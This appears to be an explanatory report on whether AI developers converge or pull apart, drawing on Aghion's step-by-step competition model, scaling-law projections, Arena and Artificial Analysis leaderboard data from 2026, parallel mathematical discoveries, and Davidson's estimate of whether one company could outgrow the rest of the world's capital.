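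AI companies compete again with every new release, so an economic model of repeated contests fits them better. Philippe Aghion and several co-authors, including Harris and Vickers, built one in which two firms are never more than one step apart, because the laggard can copy the leader's old technology for free as soon as the leader advances. The laggard has to draw level before it can take the lead.

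Each firm's investment depends on how much more it would earn after a success. Say a leader earns 10, a laggard earns nothing, and level firms earn 4 each if they compete mildly on price or 1 each if they compete fiercely. A level firm gains 6 by moving ahead under mild competition and 9 under fierce competition, so fierce competition gives it more reason to invest. Aghion and co-authors call this escaping competition. A laggard that catches up gains 4 under mild competition but only 1 under fierce competition, so fierce competition discourages it from investing.

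The share of time that the firms spend apart is

2u/(2u + v + w)

where u is the yearly rate at which each level firm makes a breakthrough, v is the rate at which a laggard catches up through its own research, and w is the rate at which it catches up by imitation. In the table, each unit of gain adds 5 percentage points to a firm's yearly rate of success.

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
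|---|---|---|
| Success rate of each level firm, u | 30% | 45% |
| Success rate of a laggard, v | 20% | 5% |
| Time spent apart if imitation, w, is 10% | 67% | 86% |
| Time spent apart if imitation, w, is 50% | 46% | 62% |

Fierce competition speeds up research between evenly matched firms, but once one pulls ahead, it keeps the gap open for longer because the laggard has little reason to catch up. Faster imitation narrows the gap. The example ignores foresight, which would make catching up more attractive, since a firm that draws level might later lead, and would make leading less attractive when imitation is fast. In 2005, Aghion and co-authors reported that British industries innovated most when competition was moderate, as the model predicts if competition encourages research by evenly matched firms but discourages it by laggards.

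The large AI companies have mostly kept trying to catch up when they fall behind. In early September 2026, Google's best model ranked 10th on Artificial Analysis' index and its flagship model was more than two months late, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that Meta climbed from 43 points in April to 54 in August with three releases, leaving it seven points behind the leader. But both companies can pay for AI research out of advertising profits, so their persistence is weak evidence about what a company without such profits would do.

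A leader may also choose to let its rival catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose AI creates a risk of disaster once it gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms develop at full speed and the gap between them stays constant. If the risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the follower develops at full speed while the leader goes a certain distance past the safe level, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. The gap can therefore close without any diffusion. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before the other responds.

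### Catching up without copying

Diminishing returns can also narrow a gap. If each improvement costs more than the last, a leader that spends far more than a follower gets less and less for the difference. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, apply this to the computing power used to train AI. They measure a model by its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text:

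loss = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

C is computing power, adjusted for algorithm quality. No model can get its loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Each doubling of C removes about 10 percent of the loss above 1.7.

In one projection, a "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year, while the leading developer starts with the same budget and multiplies it by 3.57 each year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The gap between their models' losses grows for about three years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing.

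This result assumes that both developers get the better algorithms, which somebody has to discover, so it may involve copying. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the leader kept every improvement in algorithms to itself and the meek developer gained only from cheaper hardware.

| Year | Leader's training budget | Loss gap, shared algorithms | Loss gap, secret algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
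| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 0.39 |

When both developers keep their algorithms secret, the gap peaks at 0.55 after nearly six years, compared with a peak of 0.20 when they share them. The secret-algorithm gap then narrows, so diminishing returns alone can produce convergence, but after 15 years it is still almost twice the shared-algorithm peak. Most of the fast convergence in the original result therefore comes from diffusion.

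The loss gap shrinks because both developers approach the same floor, but the leader pulls further ahead in relative terms. With shared algorithms, the meek developer's loss above the floor is 2.7 times the leader's in year 5, 7 times in year 10 and 19 times in year 15. The log of this ratio grows at a steady rate indefinitely.

Which of these gaps matters depends on what people want from AI. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by the same group, compare two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often. The other wants the AI to complete the longest possible task at an acceptable risk of failure. If every task is a chain of steps and one error ruins it, the same pair of models can converge for the first engineer and diverge for the second:

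| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step, early | 0.1% | 1% | |
| Success on a 10-step task | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| Longest task with even odds of success | 693 steps | 69 steps | 10-fold |
| Error rate per step, later | 0.01% | 0.2% | |
| Success on a 10-step task | 99.9% | 98% | 2 points |
| Longest task with even odds of success | 6,931 steps | 346 steps | 20-fold |

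Fogelson and colleagues prove that two developers' scores on any measure with a ceiling eventually converge, even if one developer's computing power grows exponentially faster than the other's. Without a ceiling, scores normally converge only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. At exactly that rate, a developer would have to square its computing power, for example from a million units to a trillion, to gain each additional point, and the leader would keep a constant lead. Task length grows much faster than this, so a leader that keeps outspending its followers should keep extending its lead on that measure.

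The best chess programs still improve with more computing power, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. A better program is therefore no use to someone who only wants to beat human players, though it might help a great deal in a tournament between programs. Similarly, customers who buy routine translation from an AI company may stop caring which model is best, while those who buy month-long research projects may still care.

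### Crowding at the top

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives a more general condition for convergence. At every step, a company that is behind must close some minimum fraction of its gap, and returns to investment must diminish towards zero so that the leader slows down.

Both parts of the condition are necessary. If a company closes 48 percent of its gap with each release while the leader gains 20 points between releases, the gap settles at about 42 points just before each release and 22 just after. If the leader gains only 5 points between releases, the gap settles at about 10 and 5. It disappears only if the leader's gains fall to zero. As in the Nelson–Phelps equation, a follower that catches up in proportion to the gap stays behind as long as the leader keeps improving.

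Raman and colleagues prove that competition produces the required catch-up if a lagging company can still improve easily where it is far behind. This assumption could fail for a company that is short of chips, because it may be far behind and still find it hard to improve.

In user ratings on Arena, companies that were further behind in a category such as coding, mathematics or creative writing tended to improve more there with their next top model. Across 12 developers, being 10 points further behind went with 4.8 points more improvement. Some of this is luck, because a company whose model gets an unluckily low rating will appear both further behind and more improved when its next model is rated. An estimate based on splitting a sample of votes into random halves attributes about 1 point of the 4.8 to luck.

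The comparison controls for each company's usual rate of improvement in each category, so it shows that companies improve most when they are unusually far behind. It does not show that weak companies are catching up with strong ones overall.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the 10th shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the top model and the 50th shrank by 66 percent. Part of this narrowing is due to the larger number of models, since the 10th-best of 400 will usually be closer to the top than the 10th-best of 100. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. At a 100-point gap, users would prefer the leader's answer about 64 percent of the time.

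Use has also become less concentrated. Raman and colleagues tracked the effective number of developers on the marketplace OpenRouter, which is the number of equally large developers that would produce the same concentration. If one developer has 70 percent of use and three have 10 percent each, the effective number is 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026, OpenRouter's effective number rose 2.7-fold, measured by text processed rather than money.

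Companies with similar overall ratings have different strengths. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic do relatively well at following instructions and handling long questions, while those from Google and Meta do relatively well at creative writing. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the company was either stronger in every quarter than its overall rating would suggest or weaker in every quarter. A customer may therefore have good reason to use several companies' models even if none is best overall.

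Harder tests show less crowding. The Artificial Analysis index combines nine sets of tests, including office work, software engineering and physics, and these were some of its scores in late November 2026:

| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
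| Alibaba | Qwen4 Max | 43 |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 35 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 |

The figures come from Artificial Analysis, except Google's, which the programmer Willison took from a Google slide. Three companies are within 4 points of one another, and the others are spread over a wide range below them. Economists call this pattern club convergence when it occurs among countries.

Among the leading companies, the lead has changed hands, and its size has shown no clear trend. In January 2026 the same three companies were within 2 points of each other on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic at 66 and its closest rivals, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 61. Eight days later OpenAI tied Anthropic at about 40 percent of the cost per task, according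 to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Google then passed both before Anthropic retook the lead.

Companies can also compete on cost. In late November the top model cost $26.54 per test task and the second-ranked model cost $4. A customer with a fixed budget could run the second model more than six times for every run of the first, which for many purposes would be worth more than a 3-point higher score.

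### The same discovery twice

Companies at a similar level sometimes make the same discovery at almost the same time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic dated its model's core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its refutation.

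If two companies have similar models and work on the same famous problems, either could gain only days even by keeping its methods completely secret. But discoveries made close together are not always independent, as a dispute from the previous month shows. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun only a week earlier, after its researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical problems that includes this one. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents, at a cost of millions of dollars.

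The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had made progress on the same problem in August. Buckmaster alleged that rumors of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish, according to Scientific American. The magazine also reports that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach that OpenAI's model used.

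If Buckmaster is right, this was diffusion by rumor, and it took at most a few weeks. If not, the common starting point may explain the coincidence. In both cases OpenAI could act on the news quickly because it already had a strong model and a lot of computing power. A company without them might have heard the same rumor and been unable to act on it.

These cases also attract attention because they are coincidences. Nobody has counted the discoveries that only one company's AI has made, so the cases cannot show how common parallel discovery is.

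### Why leading firms may still pull away

Across the economy as a whole, leading firms have been pulling ahead of the rest. In a 2016 study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal compared the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with all the others. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8 percent a year at the leading firms and 0.6 percent at the others. In services, the rates were 3.6 and 0.4 percent. Over 12 years, these differences widen the log gap in output per worker by about 0.26 in manufacturing and 0.38 in services.

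Membership of the leading group changes from year to year, so a wider gap does not mean that any particular firm will stay in it. Higher prices can also look like higher productivity in such data, but Andrews and colleagues still found divergence after trying to correct for this.

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates studied why US markets had become more concentrated, profits had risen and fewer new firms had appeared. They compared possible causes using a step-by-step model of the same family as Aghion's, and found that slower diffusion from leading firms to laggards best explained all these trends together. They inferred the slowdown from its supposed effects, so a cause that their model leaves out could be responsible instead. They mentioned the growing use of data that only large firms have as one possible reason for slower diffusion.

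AI developers may be an exception to the divergence in the OECD data, because they hire from one another, publish part of their work and can query each other's products. The firms that use AI look more like the ones in that data. An insurance company can buy the same model as its most productive rival on the day it comes out, but it still has to reorganize its work. The productivity gap between such firms could therefore grow even if AI developers converge.

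Several forces also favor concentration among AI developers. Training a model costs about the same however many people use it. If staying at the front costs $20 billion a year, a company with $80 billion in revenue has to spend a quarter of its revenue, while one with $20 billion has to spend all of it. User data may also help the company with the most users, as in Zhang and Zhang's model, but how much is uncertain.

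Rewards can also depend on rank. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader can win every time, even when its advantage has shrunk almost to nothing. OpenRouter's figures suggest that most customers don't choose this way, since models within 150 points of the Arena leader, including the leader, account for 70 percent of use.

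Computing power is probably the strongest of these forces, because companies compete for a limited supply of it. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests that a company with a temporary lead in algorithms could outbid its rivals for most of the world's AI chips, either because its demonstrations attract more investment or because it earns more from each chip. Even if its rivals later learned its algorithms, they might have too few chips to catch up, so the company would keep its lead for longer. A rival with other income and its own chips, such as Google, would be the hardest to shut out.

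### One company against the world

Davidson asks whether, in the extreme case, one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, because cognitive labor alone does not produce cars or food. It would have to get that capital before another company automated AI research and ended the monopoly.

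Buying enough capital is impossible. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, so even a company spending $1 trillion a year would barely make a difference. It would have to build factories and robots that build more of themselves. Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left. If the stock doubles every month, the company ends up with

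$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has, provided that the rest of the world's capital stays at about $400 trillion. The next table varies his assumptions.

| Starting capital | Time before rivals catch up | Doubling time needed to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1.0 months |
| $10 trillion | 9 months | 1.7 months |
| $1 trillion | 24 months | 2.8 months |
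| $1 trillion | 8.6 years | 12 months |

Starting capital makes surprisingly little difference, because ten times as much removes only 3.3 of the 8.6 doublings needed. Time matters more, because with the one-year doubling time Davidson originally expected soon after AGI, the monopoly would have to last more than eight years. He therefore thought a company would probably not succeed, though he has since become less skeptical.

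The four largest cloud companies together expected to invest less than one trillion dollars in 2026, and most of their money goes into data centers, which cannot build copies of themselves. A company that began with data centers would need to trade AI services for factories and materials, and its suppliers could raise their prices or refuse to sell.

A company can coordinate its own sales, so it is less likely to give away its technology than a country whose businesses compete with each other. But a company has no army and cannot make laws. Davidson expects that it would have to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases and try to make the government dependent on its services, while the government would have strong national security reasons to stop it.

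Present conditions also look far from the monopoly. In September 2026, Anthropic's 5-point lead on the Artificial Analysis index lasted eight days. A monopoly could exist without showing up in public scores, though, because a company planning to use its best model to build industry would have good reason not to release it.
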